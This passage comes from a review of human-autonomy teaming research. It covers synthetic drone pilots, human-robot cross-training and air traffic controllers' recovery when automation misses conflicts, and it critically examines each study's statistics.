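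People may also treat a partner differently because they believe it is software. The researchers tested this in an earlier experiment with twenty crews, all with human pilots. They told the navigators and photographers in half the crews that the pilot was software. Those crews made more suggestions to each other (696 in total, versus 511), although the average difference was not significant. They also reported less workload by the last mission and liked the pilot more. Their mission scores were almost the same as the other crews' (256 versus 259). The belief may have been weak, since 90% of those told the pilot was software later said they had suspected a person, though the researchers admit that their question could have prompted this answer.

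### Three kinds of pilot

Thirty crews took part in the main experiment. Ten had the software pilot, ten had an inexperienced human pilot, and ten had a researcher who knew the task well and followed a script of questions to get information to the right people in time. Each crew flew five missions of up to 40 minutes, usually with eleven or twelve targets. The averages were:

| | Software pilot | Novice pilot | Expert pilot |
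|---|---|---|---|
| Mission score (out of 1,000) | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score (out of 1,000) | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Target processing (out of 1,000) | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Observers' rating of teamwork (1 to 5) | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |
| Status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Questions about others' status, first mission | 5.5 | 14.2 | 17.9 |
| Questions about others' status, last mission | 5.8 | 7.4 | 12.7 |

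The mission score depends most on how quickly a crew takes good photographs. The target processing score starts at 1,000 points and drops by one for each second near the target and by 200 for a bad or missed photograph. The software crews' deficit of 46 points against the novice crews amounts to 46 extra seconds per target, about one more bad or missed photograph for every four targets, or a mix of the two.

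McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018) conclude in *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* that crews with the software pilot performed as well at the mission level as the all-human novice crews. The software-pilot crews averaged higher, but not significantly so. With only ten crews of each kind, the study could easily have missed a real difference in either direction.

In four of the software's fifty missions, it stopped interacting with its partners, even when they sent well-structured messages on time. The researchers treated the scores from these missions as missing and replaced them with statistical estimates, so the comparison also leaves out these failures. That is reasonable for measuring how well the software works as a teammate when it is running, but a manager deciding whether to use it would most need to know about those four missions. They suggest a failure rate p of about 8%, and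 they are the only missions in which people had to cope with a pilot that had stopped responding. The published results do not include how people coped, so the extra time after a failure, F, remains unknown.

The experiment also does not isolate the effect of communication, because the expert presumably flew better as well as communicating better. Still, only the expert's crews improved their mission scores with practice, even though their navigators and photographers were as new to the task as those in the other crews. The software crews' scores declined from the first mission to the last.

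### Pushing and pulling information

*Pushing* information means sending it before anyone asks, and *pulling* it means asking for it. The navigator pushes by announcing the next target while the photographer is still busy with the current one. The pilot pulls by asking where to go next.

Pulling is slower because it takes two messages. With the delay Cooke and colleagues measured, an answer arrives at least 21 seconds after the question, plus the time to type both. A person also has to know that something is missing before asking for it. A pilot who has not heard of a new altitude limit has no reason to ask about it. Pushing avoids both problems, but it takes good team awareness because the sender must know what the partner will need and when. Specialists may find this difficult because they have never done the partner's job.

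*Team Coordination of Team Situation Awareness in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2019) describes effective communication in the drone task as anticipation, with members sending information before they are asked (pushing) rather than requesting it (pulling). The group also found that, in crews of all kinds, pushing was more closely associated with good performance than pulling was. In the earlier all-human experiment, people sent more status updates as they gained experience and tended to ask fewer questions.

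Cooke and colleagues report that the software crews asked for information more than they volunteered it. The counts only partly support this. These crews sent the fewest status updates and repeated requests more often, averaging 0.71 repeats compared with 0.47 in novice crews and 0.41 in expert crews. But they also asked the fewest questions about each other's status. Such questions became rarer with practice in the other crews but not in the software crews, which asked few to begin with. Other kinds of request may explain the reported pattern. On these figures, though, the software crews seem to have both requested and volunteered too little information. The message templates may be partly to blame, since people who have to fit their words into a fixed form may write only what is necessary.

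The best crews also asked the most questions. Their expert pilot deliberately pulled information when a partner was likely to have it and the crew would soon need it. Pulling can be useful because a question can remind a navigator to send something, and after a few missions the navigator may send it without a reminder. Cooke and colleagues therefore suggest that an agent with the expert's habits could help train human crews.

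### Roadblocks that no one can clear alone

To test a crew's awareness, the researchers introduced "roadblocks" such as a new target in the middle of a mission. Jamie Gorman, Cooke and colleagues developed this approach, called *Coordinated Awareness of Situation by Teams* (CAST). A crew is aware in this sense if the members who need to act notice the change, share the right information and respond in time.

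When a new target appears near the route, the navigator has to fit it into the plan and tell the pilot the target's limits. The photographer has to tell the pilot what the camera needs, and the pilot has to fly to the target. An observer can record who notices the change directly, who hears of it from someone else, and whether the crew gets its photograph. Members with nothing to contribute don't need to know about the change.

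This differs from a freeze-probe test, which checks what each person knows. Cooke and colleagues hold that a team's thinking consists of its interactions, a view close to the idea of distributed awareness. They think a crew whose members all know the relevant facts but fail to coordinate will probably fail. CAST usefully tests whether knowledge reaches the person who can use it, without interrupting the work. But a crew can understand a new target perfectly and still miss it because the pilot flies badly. A crew can also clear the roadblock while its photographer has no idea where the drone is, which would matter if the photographer later had to take over.

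The odds of clearing a roadblock were 4.17 times as high for expert crews as for novice crews, and the odds for software crews were 0.144 times those for expert crews. For example, if novice crews cleared half of their roadblocks, expert crews would clear about 81% and software crews about 38%. The difference between software and novice crews was not significant. Software and novice crews also faced fewer roadblocks, because roadblocks appeared only when the drone reached certain points and these crews made less progress.

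Grimm, Demir and colleagues (2018), in *Team situation awareness in human-autonomy teaming*, used entropy to measure how much these crews changed their behaviour as conditions changed. Entropy rises with the number of different arrangements a system passes through in a given time. Crews with the software pilot were rigid in their messages, their use of the controls and the movements of the drone. Novice crews varied the controls and the drone's movements more but changed their communication little. Expert crews varied all three and adapted to the most roadblocks. This fits the idea that a crew has to change who talks to whom when something unexpected happens, though clearing more roadblocks may itself have made missions more varied.

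One type of roadblock in the earlier experiment, secretly cutting the text channel between two team members, failed as a test because hardly anyone noticed. When replies normally take a while, a broken connection looks the same as a busy colleague. Such a failure is easier to spot when a partner sends regular updates, because silence is then unusual.

### Soldiers who could swap tasks

Drone crew members kept the same roles throughout. In *A Cognitive Efficiency Approach to Assessing Workload-Performance Trade-Offs in Human-Autonomy Teams*, Mullins and Fiore (2025) studied 28 US soldiers who could sometimes exchange tasks during a mission. The soldiers formed two teams of fourteen, each with two squads. Each squad had three drivers, three gunners and a commander, who operated one crewed combat vehicle and two robotic ones in a simulator. Each team completed ten missions over five days.

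In half of the missions, the teams had a decision support system with two tools. One alerted soldiers to events in which switching tasks or starting a set manoeuvre might help. The other let them reassign tasks, so that a soldier driving a robotic vehicle could, for example, switch to watching the surroundings for another vehicle. The alerts slightly raised the degree of automation, while the reassignment tool allowed the soldiers to specialise less. Because the teams had both tools in the same missions, their effects cannot be separated in the results. Mullins and Fiore also do not report how often soldiers switched tasks.

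They measured *cognitive efficiency*, which compares a team's performance with the workload that each member reports:

E = zP − zW

Here zP is how many standard deviations faster than average the team completed the mission, and zW is how many standard deviations above average the member's workload was on the NASA-TLX questionnaire, excluding its question about performance. A driver whose mission was one standard deviation faster than average, with a workload half a standard deviation above average, scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A driver whose mission was half a standard deviation slower than average, with a workload one standard deviation below average, also scores −0.5 − (−1) = 0.5. The measure gives a standard deviation of speed the same weight as a standard deviation of workload, but a manager may weigh them differently.

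With the support system, average efficiency rose from −0.27 to −0.07 in one team and from −0.70 to 0.00 in the other. Mullins and Fiore conclude that the system improved performance by more than it added to workload. They do not report mission times and workload separately, so the soldiers may have finished sooner, felt less burdened, or both. Members of the team that gained more knew each other less well, and the researchers suggest that the system made up for this. With only two teams, any other difference between them could explain the larger gain.

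Drivers and gunners benefited about equally, while the four commanders benefited much less. Everyone in a team shares the same mission time, so this difference must come from workload. The system evidently relieved commanders less than the others, or added to their work. Mullins and Fiore think commanders had to evaluate each suggestion before passing it on. Bainbridge gives a similar example of an operator who had to check a computer aid as well as make the decisions. The evidence on roles is inconsistent, though, because the system's effect did not differ significantly between roles in the researchers' fullest statistical model.

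The shared mission times also make the main result less certain than it looks. The 28 soldiers could supply 280 efficiency scores, but the two teams completed only 20 missions in total. The analysis accounted for repeated scores from the same soldier, but not for 14 soldiers sharing each mission time.

Mullins and Fiore did not test what the soldiers knew, but they recorded the soldiers' speech and used a program to count certain types of words. With the support system, soldiers used more words associated with reflection and had a more positive tone. Words about perception, as in "They are on your left", did not increase significantly. Such words are the most likely to accompany pushed information, so there is no sign that the soldiers told each other more about what they saw.

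### Is the extra communication worth it?

A rough calculation for the drone crews suggests that keeping people informed would not slow routine work, because status updates would save more time than they take even in a mission without a failure. Expert crews sent about eleven more updates per mission than software crews. If each takes a total of 20 seconds to write and read, the extra updates use less than four minutes of the crew's time. The expert crews also did 119 points better on each target. If better communication accounts for only a tenth of this, or about 12 seconds per target, three people would each save a little more than two minutes over eleven targets, or about six and a half minutes altogether.

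That depends on sending the right messages. In the experiment with only human pilots, crews that sent more messages tended to perform worse. The correlation of −0.34 would not be significant with twenty crews, and being in trouble probably makes crews write more. But a message that arrives while the photographer is focusing the camera may take up more than the 20 seconds assumed in the calculation.

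Timing also mattered in experiments with software agents. *Learning to Interrupt in Language-based Multi-agent Communication* (2026) tested language models that could interrupt a partner once they had enough information. Models that had learned when to interrupt communicated less and completed at least as many tasks. Interrupting at random, or simply telling the models in a prompt that they could interrupt, led to more rounds of messages and fewer completed tasks.

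### Would a language model make a better pilot?

The software pilot's trouble with ordinary English is the result least likely to apply to current language models. Its partners had to use templates, while people can write to these models much as they would to a colleague. It is less certain that the models will give people the information they need.

Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, tested 19 models in small teams. They scored each model only on tasks it could solve alone when given all the facts, so that a low score would reflect poor teamwork. In one group of tests, a teammate had the decisive fact but did not realise that it mattered, and the model had to draw it out, which is a form of pulling. The flagship models of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed 88% of these tests, compared with 30% for open-weight models. In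 another group, the team needed something that was nobody's job, and the model had to act without being asked, which is closer to pushing. The flagship models averaged 73%, with individual scores from 54% to 87%, and the open-weight models averaged 16%.

The best of these models would therefore probably ask better questions than the ACT-R pilot, though their initiative still varies widely. But their teammates were other language models and a scripted partner, so the tests could not show what a human navigator would learn from working with them.

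People may not communicate more when their AI teammate does. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), people controlled a simulated vehicle with an AI agent that handled the thrust. The agent spoke more often and for longer than its human partners, yet the mixed teams communicated less overall than all-human teams. According to the paper, this may have contributed to the mixed teams' lower performance. Both kinds of team talked more when the rules allowed more open communication.

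Mixed teams do not always do worse. In a simulated emergency-response task, *Who/What Is My Teammate?* found that teams of people and AI agents had better team awareness and higher scores than all-human teams. Members' perceptions of how well their team thought together did not predict its performance. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a field experiment with 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble, found that individuals using generative AI performed as well on product development problems as teams without it. They did not have to follow a partner's actions with an aircraft, so the result provides little evidence about awareness in a crew.

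Some of the drone findings should hold for any kind of pilot. Crew members will still need answers to their questions, and the navigator will still have to find out about course changes that only the pilot knows about. Results from the expert crews also suggest that one member's habits can change how the others communicate. A more direct test would use a language model as the pilot, introduce the same roadblocks, and then switch the model off during a mission to see whether the navigator and photographer know enough to carry on.

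## Human-robot cross-training: learning the partner's role

A navigator who has never flown the drone may not realise how early the pilot needs to hear about an altitude limit. In *cross-training*, team members learn about each other's jobs before they start work, then do their own, so the team stays specialised. In *Human-Robot Cross-Training*, Nikolaidis and Shah (2013) tried this with people and an industrial robot. People who had swapped roles with the robot in a simulator later worked with it more smoothly than people who had trained it by giving rewards.

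In the warehouse, the packer might spend a morning picking orders and learn which products are easy to confuse and why some orders take longer than others. Months later, the packer would not know from that experience which aisle the robot is in. Cross-training can provide general knowledge of a partner's role, but people still need messages or a display to follow what the partner is doing at the moment. The general knowledge may make those messages easier to interpret.

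### Being told, watching and doing

Cross-training comes in three forms. In *positional clarification*, someone tells team members about the other roles. In *positional modelling*, they watch someone perform those roles, and in *positional rotation*, they do the other jobs themselves. For example, the packer could read a description of picking, follow the robot for an hour, or pick some orders.

Explaining the partner's role is the quickest method and works even for jobs that the learner could never do. *Trust and Acceptance of Multi-Robot Systems "in the Wild"* (2023), which describes an EU project on inspection robots, uses "cross-training" in this sense, with the roboticists explaining before an inspection what each robot can do. Rotating roles takes longer, but it should also teach things that an experienced worker would forget to mention.

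### What human teams gained

In *The Impact of Cross-Training on Team Functioning*, Volpe, Cannon-Bowers and colleagues (1996) randomly assigned 80 male students to work with or without cross-training, under high or low workload. Cross-training improved teamwork, communication and performance. The researchers found no interaction between cross-training and workload, though they had expected one.

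*The impact of cross-training and workload on team functioning* (Cannon-Bowers, Salas and colleagues, 1998) reports a follow-up in which 40 teams of three performed a simulated radar task. Rotation increased members' knowledge of the other roles, but cross-training mattered only under high workload. That would make sense if busy members have no time to ask questions and must rely on what they already know, but the two experiments had different results on the effect of workload.

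In 2002, Michelle Marks and colleagues published two experiments on how cross-training affects *shared mental models*, which are similar ideas among team members about who should do what and when. The experiments used computer simulations, with 45 and 49 teams. In both, cross-training made team members' models more similar. Teams with more similar models also performed better, and better coordination explained the link. The two experiments gave inconsistent results on how thorough the training had to be. Nikolaidis and Shah nevertheless cite this work, along with the 1998 study, as evidence that rotation has the strongest link with performance.

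*The impact of cross-training on team processes and performance* (Sabella, 2000), a dissertation by one of Marks's co-authors, probably describes the first experiment in more detail. In it, 135 psychology students flew simulated helicopter missions in teams of three. Some were told about the other roles and others watched them being performed. Cross-training made the members' mental models more accurate and more similar (two members can agree about a job and both be wrong), but only accuracy predicted how well a team coordinated. Neither accuracy nor similarity predicted how often or how well members stepped in to help each other, although such help did predict performance. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes cross-training will prepare people to take over.

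Shorter cross-training seems to teach less. *Improving Teams' Interpositional Knowledge Through Cross Training* (Cooke, Cannon-Bowers and Kiekel, 2000) compared full cross-training with a quicker version that covered only the concepts of teamwork. Teams with the full version learned more about each other's roles than any other group, but there was only weak evidence that they performed better, and minimal evidence that teams with the quick version did.

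Other kinds of training may prepare teams better for surprises. Gorman, Cooke and Amazeen (2010), in *Training adaptive teams*, trained 26 drone crews in one of three ways: cross-training, practising a standard procedure, or *perturbation training*, which restricted how members could interact during practice so that they had to find new ways to coordinate. Three of the nine missions tested how the crews handled new situations. Perturbation-trained crews did significantly better than the others in two of these, while cross-trained crews had the highest average in the third and gained shared knowledge of teamwork. The ranking is uncertain because each method had only eight or nine crews, but *Testing three team training strategies in intact teams* (2007), a meta-analysis, similarly found that training in coordination and adaptation contributed more to performance than cross-training did.

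Overall, cross-training increases what people know about each other's jobs fairly reliably, and it improves performance less reliably.

### Swapping roles with a drilling robot

In Nikolaidis and Shah's experiment, a person and a robot called Abbie fastened screws in three positions. The person placed the screws and Abbie drilled them. People had different preferences even for this simple job. Some wanted each screw drilled before they placed the next, while others wanted to place all three first.

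The 36 participants, recruited at MIT, described how they liked to work. The researchers then gave the robot a starting plan that clearly conflicted with each participant's preference, so it had something to learn. They randomly assigned participants to either swap roles with the robot or give it rewards. Both groups trained in a virtual environment, where each participant controlled a second, human-shaped robot.

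The robot's plan was a *Markov decision process*, a standard model for choosing actions when their outcomes are uncertain. Its two main parts are:

- T(s, a, s′), the probability that the job will move from situation s to situation s′ if the robot takes action a. What happens next depends on what the person does, so T contains the robot's predictions about the person.
- R(s, a), the reward the robot expects for taking action a in situation s. The robot uses R and T together to work out its plan.

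Cross-training alternates between two phases. In the *forward phase*, the person places and the robot drills, as they will at work. The robot counts what the person does and updates T. Suppose it starts as if it had already drilled four screws, and the person had placed the next screw during two of them and waited during the other two. It then gives each action a probability of 50%. If the person places the next screw in all three training rounds, the count becomes five out of seven, and the probability of that action rises to 71%.

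In the *rotation phase*, the person drills and the robot places the screws, choosing its moves according to the probabilities in T. The person is therefore working with a rough copy of their own habits. Each time the person drills or waits, the robot adds a fixed amount r to the reward for doing the same in that situation:

R(s, a) ← R(s, a) + r

If the person drills the first screw immediately, the robot's reward for doing the same increases. After the two phases, the robot calculates a new plan from the updated T and R, and the next round begins.

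In the other group, the person placed screws in every round and rated each of the robot's actions as good, neutral or bad. The robot learned from these ratings with Sarsa(λ), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. The robot can learn from a bad rating that it should not have drilled at that moment, but not what it should have done instead. When the two swap roles, the person shows the robot the preferred action directly and experiences the robot's side of the job.

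### What changed when they worked together

After training, participants chose the drilling action they wanted at each stage of the job. Nikolaidis and Shah measured agreement as the share of these choices that matched the robot's plan. Participants then did the job with the real robot, while the researchers recorded how long both were moving at once and how long each was idle. The averages were:

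| | Swapped roles | Gave rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the robot's actions (0 to 1) | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Both moving at once | 5.44 s | 3.18 s |
| Person idle | 7.19 s | 10.17 s |
| Robot idle | 4.61 s | 9.22 s |
| "I trusted Abbie to do the right thing at the right time" (1 to 5) | 3.84 | 2.82 |

Participants who had swapped roles spent 71% more time than the reward group moving at the same time as the robot. Nikolaidis and Shah also report that these participants were idle for 41% less time, but the averages give a reduction of 29%; the reward group was idle for 41% longer. Some members of the reward group stood back while the robot was moving.

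The movement and idle times cover only the 20 participants who said they preferred to place the next screw while the robot drilled the previous one. Comparing people with the same preference is reasonable, because someone who likes to place all the screws first will leave the robot idle however well it has learned, but each group then has only about ten people. The p-values for the four measures of smooth teamwork, including distance from the robot, ranged from 0.02 to 0.04, and none would be significant after a strict correction for four tests. The difference in agreement is better supported (p < 0.01).

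The researchers left completion time for later work. Less idle time does not guarantee that a job finishes sooner, so the results don't show whether this one did.

The two groups also differed in more than whether they swapped roles. The group that swapped demonstrated the right actions, while the other rated the robot's attempts, and the robot used a different learning algorithm in each case. With only three rounds of training, a robot that is shown what to do has a large advantage over one that learns by trial and error. The benefit may therefore have come from the demonstrations, which a person could also give without sharing a job with the robot. Researchers could test this by pairing each cross-trained robot with a newcomer who had the same preference but had never swapped roles. If the newcomers did as well as the original partners, the important learning would have taken place in the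 robot.

### Better prediction or lasting awareness?

The agreement score is weak evidence of what participants learned. The robot began with a plan they disliked, so agreement could rise from 0 to 1 through changes in the robot alone. A robot that just followed each participant's written preference would score close to 1.

A second measure, the *entropy rate*, concerns the robot's uncertainty about the person's next action:

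H = −Σ μ(s) Σ T(s, π(s), s′) log T(s, π(s), s′)

Here π(s) is the robot's action in situation s, and μ(s) is how often that situation occurs. The inner sum runs over what may happen next, and the outer sum over all situations. In the example above, the robot's uncertainty about whether the person will place a screw or wait is 1 bit at 50% and 0.86 bits at 71%. Among the 28 participants who kept the same preference throughout, uncertainty after the last round had fallen significantly further in the group that swapped roles (p = 0.04). This is evidence that the robot could predict the person better, but team awareness also requires that the person can predict the robot.

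The person's idle time is the closest measure of whether they knew what the robot would do next. Nikolaidis and Shah observed that some participants waited because they were unsure of the robot's next action, and others because the robot had not learned their preference. The researchers do not report how often each happened, so the reduction in idle time could reflect a better-informed person, a better-trained robot or both.

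The researchers also did not test whether the knowledge lasted, since participants worked with the real robot after training and did not return for a retest. Nobody paused the task to ask participants what the robot would do next, and the robot never failed. Participants had practised the order and timing of drilling by controlling a virtual robot, which would not have taught them to handle a real drill. The results therefore suggest that cross-training improves mutual prediction on a short task, mostly the robot's prediction of the person, but they do not show whether people would be readier to take over.

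Better predictions by the robot could still help with safety. In a later version of the work, *Improved human–robot team performance through cross-training*, Nikolaidis, Lasota and colleagues (2015) discuss using the robot's uncertainty to detect human errors. A robot that has learned a person's routine could flag a departure from it, though the person may simply have changed their mind.

### Little recent work on swapping roles

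There seems to be little research from 2025 or 2026 in which people and learning agents swap roles. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (2025) reviews 77 studies and groups them under terms such as mutual adaptation and co-learning, which don't require partners to swap roles. *Co-Creative Learning via Metropolis-Hastings Interaction between Humans and AI* (2025) mentions role-alternating training only as earlier work.

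The recent experiment closest to cross-training compares reading about an AI partner with practising alongside it. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) had 60 people search a map for targets, each flying one simulated aircraft while an agent flew another. A third first read a six-page description of the agent, a third had a practice round with it, and the rest did neither. The agent followed fixed rules, so only the person could learn.

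Average scores were almost the same: 1,287 points after reading, 1,295 after practice and 1,275 without either. Situation awareness, measured with 48 freeze-probe questions per person, was also similar. These questions covered the positions of the two aircraft and the damage they had taken, which people can learn from the screen without understanding the agent. Participants also answered three questions about what the agent would do in a given situation. The reading and practice groups both averaged about 1.8 correct answers, compared with 1.5 in the unprepared group, but the difference was not significant.

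Preparation did change how people divided the work. The agent's aircraft could withstand more damage, and people who knew this were more likely to send it to identify weapons, the dangerous part of the job. Those who had read the description tended to leave that part entirely to the agent. Learning about a partner can therefore lead to more specialisation. The unprepared group began to adopt the same strategy in later rounds, so at least part of the benefit came from starting to use it sooner.

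### What swapping costs

Nikolaidis and Shah noticed that swapping roles took slightly longer than giving rewards, but they couldn't measure the difference reliably because participants often stopped to talk to them. Staff turnover may be a bigger problem. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) explains that cross-training produces a separate model for each person, so a robot that works with ten people needs ten sets of training sessions.

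Unlike having the packer pick some orders every day, cross-training leaves the routine time R unchanged. Its cost comes once, or once per refresher. If C is the training time, n the number of batches before the next refresher, and Fc the extra time after a failure with a cross-trained person, training saves time when

C < n × p × (Fs − Fc)

Suppose two hours of practice would reduce the warehouse's recovery time from 50 minutes to 30, and 5% of batches fail. The training then saves an average of one minute per batch, so it takes 120 batches to recover the two hours. If the packer forgets how to pick after 60 batches, the training saves less time than it took. The most important number in the formula may therefore be n, which the drilling experiment does not estimate.

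Some roles can't be swapped. A person can't lift a car body into place, and a robot built to lift one may be unable to connect the wiring. In a simulator, however, a person can direct a virtual lifting robot and learn when it needs space and what makes it stop. That could help them work beside the real robot and notice when something is wrong. They still couldn't do the lifting if the robot broke down, so the team would need a second robot or a crane.

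## Simulated air traffic control: taking over when automation fails

The drilling robot never broke down, so nobody had to take over from it. In simulated air traffic control, researchers make the automation fail on purpose and time how long people take to step in. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) compared automation that resolved conflicts between aircraft with automation that only pointed them out. When the automation missed a conflict, people who were used to having conflicts resolved for them took about 12 seconds longer to deal with it than people who were used to having them pointed out. The study varied how much the machine did and decided, so the result concerns autonomy rather than specialisation.

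### Four stages at which a machine can help

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft a minimum distance apart. In Griffiths and colleagues' simulation, two aircraft were in *conflict* if they were going to come within five nautical miles of each other horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, distinguish four stages at which a machine can help with such a task:

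- **Gathering information:** the machine collects each aircraft's position, altitude and speed, and might dim those that are far from any other.
- **Analysing it:** the machine projects the flight paths and highlights pairs that may come too close.
- **Recommending an action:** the machine proposes that one aircraft climb from 37,000 to 38,000 feet.
- **Acting:** the machine sends the instruction to the aircraft.

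The machine can do more or less at each stage. When recommending solutions, it might list several, offer only one, or carry one out unless the controller objects. The stages are partly independent, so a controller could leave all the analysis to the machine and still choose every action.

The degree of automation rises when a machine helps at a later stage or does more within a stage. This ranks some pairs of machines but not all. For example, the model can't be used to tell whether a machine that does all of the analysis has a higher degree of automation than one that does a little of the analysis and makes a few suggestions.

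### Early experiments with failing automation

Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's decisions. They compared five levels of control, from working without the system to full automation, and then made the system fail. When participants had low situation awareness, they took longer to decide after the failure. The amount of awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept.

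Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. Someone who only has to approve a route can judge it plausible without considering where they are and what lies ahead, which they would have to do to work it out themselves.

*Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes an experiment with ten levels of automation. Thirty students had to eliminate coloured boxes before the boxes reached the centre of a screen. There were too many to eliminate them all, so the students had to choose which ones to target. Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation handed control back three times, for a minute each time. In the other two, the experimenters stopped the task three times for a freeze-probe test.

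In normal operation, students dealt with the most boxes when they made the decisions and the computer helped to carry them out. They dealt with fewer when the computer also helped with strategy. However, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that people recovered more slowly from a failure if they hadn't been involved in carrying out the tasks. Endsley (2000) added in a talk to the Royal Aeronautical Society (*Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*) that people recovered most slowly if they had been able to queue tasks in advance. Making the decisions therefore didn't guarantee that people were ready to take over, since someone who has queued several tasks can stop watching until the queue runs out.

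### The lumberjack effect

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated, with manual work lowest. They then ranked the same conditions by outcomes such as performance or workload, and treated two conditions as tied unless they differed significantly. Few of the original reports gave effect sizes, so ranks let them include more studies.

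To compare the rankings, they used Kendall's tau (τ), a correlation that runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. If no two conditions have the same degree of automation,

τ = (A − D) / √(P × U)

Here P is the number of pairs of conditions, A is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, D is the number they put in opposite orders, and U is the number of pairs without a tied outcome. Suppose people recover best after manual work, worst after full automation, and equally well at three levels in between. Five conditions make ten pairs. In seven of them, the condition with more automation has worse recovery, and the other three are ties, so τ = −7/√(10 × 7) = −0.84. Endsley and Kiris's experiment has the same value for both recovery and awareness.

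The averages across studies were:

| Outcome as the degree of automation rises | Studies | Average τ | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.51 | <0.001 |
| Performance after a failure | 9 | −0.34 | 0.03 |
| Workload reported by participants | 12 | −0.24 | 0.06 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

With more automation, people performed better on routine work and had a somewhat lower workload, but they recovered less well when the automation failed and were less aware of the situation. Onnasch and colleagues call this the *lumberjack effect*, because the taller a tree is, the farther it falls.

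The evidence for the benefits is stronger than the evidence for the harm. Only nine studies measured recovery, and only five found that it got worse with more automation. Of the eleven that measured awareness, five found a loss, four found no effect and two found a gain. One of those two was Endsley and Kaber's experiment with ten levels of automation. Awareness tended to rise with the level of automation (τ = 0.60), as did workload (τ = 0.80), while recovery showed almost no overall relationship (τ = 0.03). The p-values also come from one-sided tests, which consider only effects in the predicted direction. Two-sided tests would give about 0.06 for recovery and 0.10 for awareness.

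The awareness category is also broad, covering freeze-probe tests, self-ratings, and errors such as following the automation's wrong advice. People can make that error for reasons other than poor awareness, so fewer than eleven studies directly tested what people knew.

Onnasch and colleagues found a much stronger pattern in six studies that compared automation up to the analysing stage with automation that also recommended or carried out actions. The average correlation with recovery was −0.90. They suggest that people stay better informed when they choose actions themselves, much as they remember words better after producing them than after only reading them. But only two of the six studies measured recovery, and both came from a Berlin group that included two of the meta-analysis's authors. The boundary between analysing and recommending is plausible, but this correlation is weak evidence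 for it.

The meta-analysis also doesn't support a medium degree of automation as a general rule, because each increase seems to bring both benefits and risks. A designer who is seriously worried about recovery should keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions. The averages don't show how many seconds that would save, because a ranking treats large and small significant differences the same. Most of the participants were students. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, also agree with criticism that such models may not describe how people operate complex systems.

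### Highlighting conflicts or resolving them

Griffiths and colleagues tested 204 students, enough to detect fairly modest differences. Each student first learned to find and resolve conflicts by hand, then controlled traffic in three half-hour scenarios, usually with about eight aircraft on the map at once. They had to accept aircraft entering the sector, hand over those leaving it, and keep aircraft from coming too close to each other.

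Half of the students had a lower degree of automation, which highlighted every pair of aircraft flying towards the same point at the same altitude. Some of these pairs would pass at a safe distance, so students had to judge which were real conflicts and resolve those themselves. For the other half, the automation resolved conflicts by sending one aircraft 1,000 feet higher, and students could read about each change in a log.

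Both kinds of automation missed the same six of the thirty conflicts. No alarm warned of a missed conflict before the aircraft got too close. The students had to notice each missed conflict, click on both aircraft and intervene.

On average, students with the higher degree of automation took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve these conflicts (p < 0.01), a difference of 0.46 standard deviations. If the times were normally distributed, a randomly chosen student with the lower degree of automation would be faster than one with the higher degree about 63% of the time. At 510 knots, an aircraft covers about 1.7 nautical miles in 12.1 seconds, a third of the required horizontal separation.

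The two groups did not differ significantly in how many of the missed conflicts they resolved (p = 0.14), and the test statistic corresponds to a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations. The response times cover only the conflicts that students resolved. Students with the higher degree of automation tended to report less workload, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but this could be chance (p = 0.08).

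Students with the lower degree of automation raised more false alarms, "resolving" near-misses that were not conflicts. This may only be because their automation highlighted near-misses. But if they were generally readier to intervene, some of their speed may have come from checking less carefully rather than from being more aware of the traffic. Griffiths and colleagues did not measure situation awareness, because the sessions were already long and a test would have interrupted the task. The experiment therefore confirms that students recovered more slowly with more automation, but it doesn't show that a loss of awareness was the cause. It also didn't measure how well students handled the conflicts that the automation caught, so it can't show how much the lower degree would reduce routine performance.

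The automation missed 20% of conflicts, so by the break-even formula, the lower degree of automation saved roughly 0.2 × 12.1 = 2.4 seconds per conflict on average. Assessing and resolving a highlighted pair by hand almost certainly takes longer. If automation missed one conflict in a thousand, the average saving would be about a hundredth of a second. The case for keeping controllers involved therefore depends on the harm a late response can do, not on working time.

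### Workload, fatigue and trust before a failure

Every three minutes, the simulation paused and students rated their workload, fatigue, trust in the automation and engagement with the task from 1 to 10. Griffiths and colleagues tested whether the last two ratings before a failure predicted how a student would respond to it.

When a student's workload was one point above their own average, their odds of resolving the missed conflict were lower by a factor of 1.75. The same rise in fatigue was associated with odds lower by a factor of 1.40, and the same rise in trust with odds higher by a factor of 1.36. For example, a student who normally resolved 80% of missed conflicts would resolve about 70% after a one-point rise in workload, 74% after a one-point rise in fatigue and 84% after a one-point rise in trust. Students who were more tired than others also resolved fewer conflicts. None of these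 ratings predicted response times when the researchers analysed both groups together.

These links may not be causal. If a missed conflict that was hard to spot happened to follow a busy period, workload would predict failure even if it had no effect. Fatigue could also explain the links, because it usually builds up during a session and the statistical model didn't include how long students had been working.

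The results also conflict with an earlier experiment by the same group, which used the same higher degree of automation and 102 students. In that experiment, students responded more slowly after their trust had risen, especially if they already trusted the automation more than others did. Students whose fatigue was generally low responded faster when it rose. Neither result appeared in the later experiment. Designers should therefore be cautious about using trust and fatigue ratings to decide when a person needs help.

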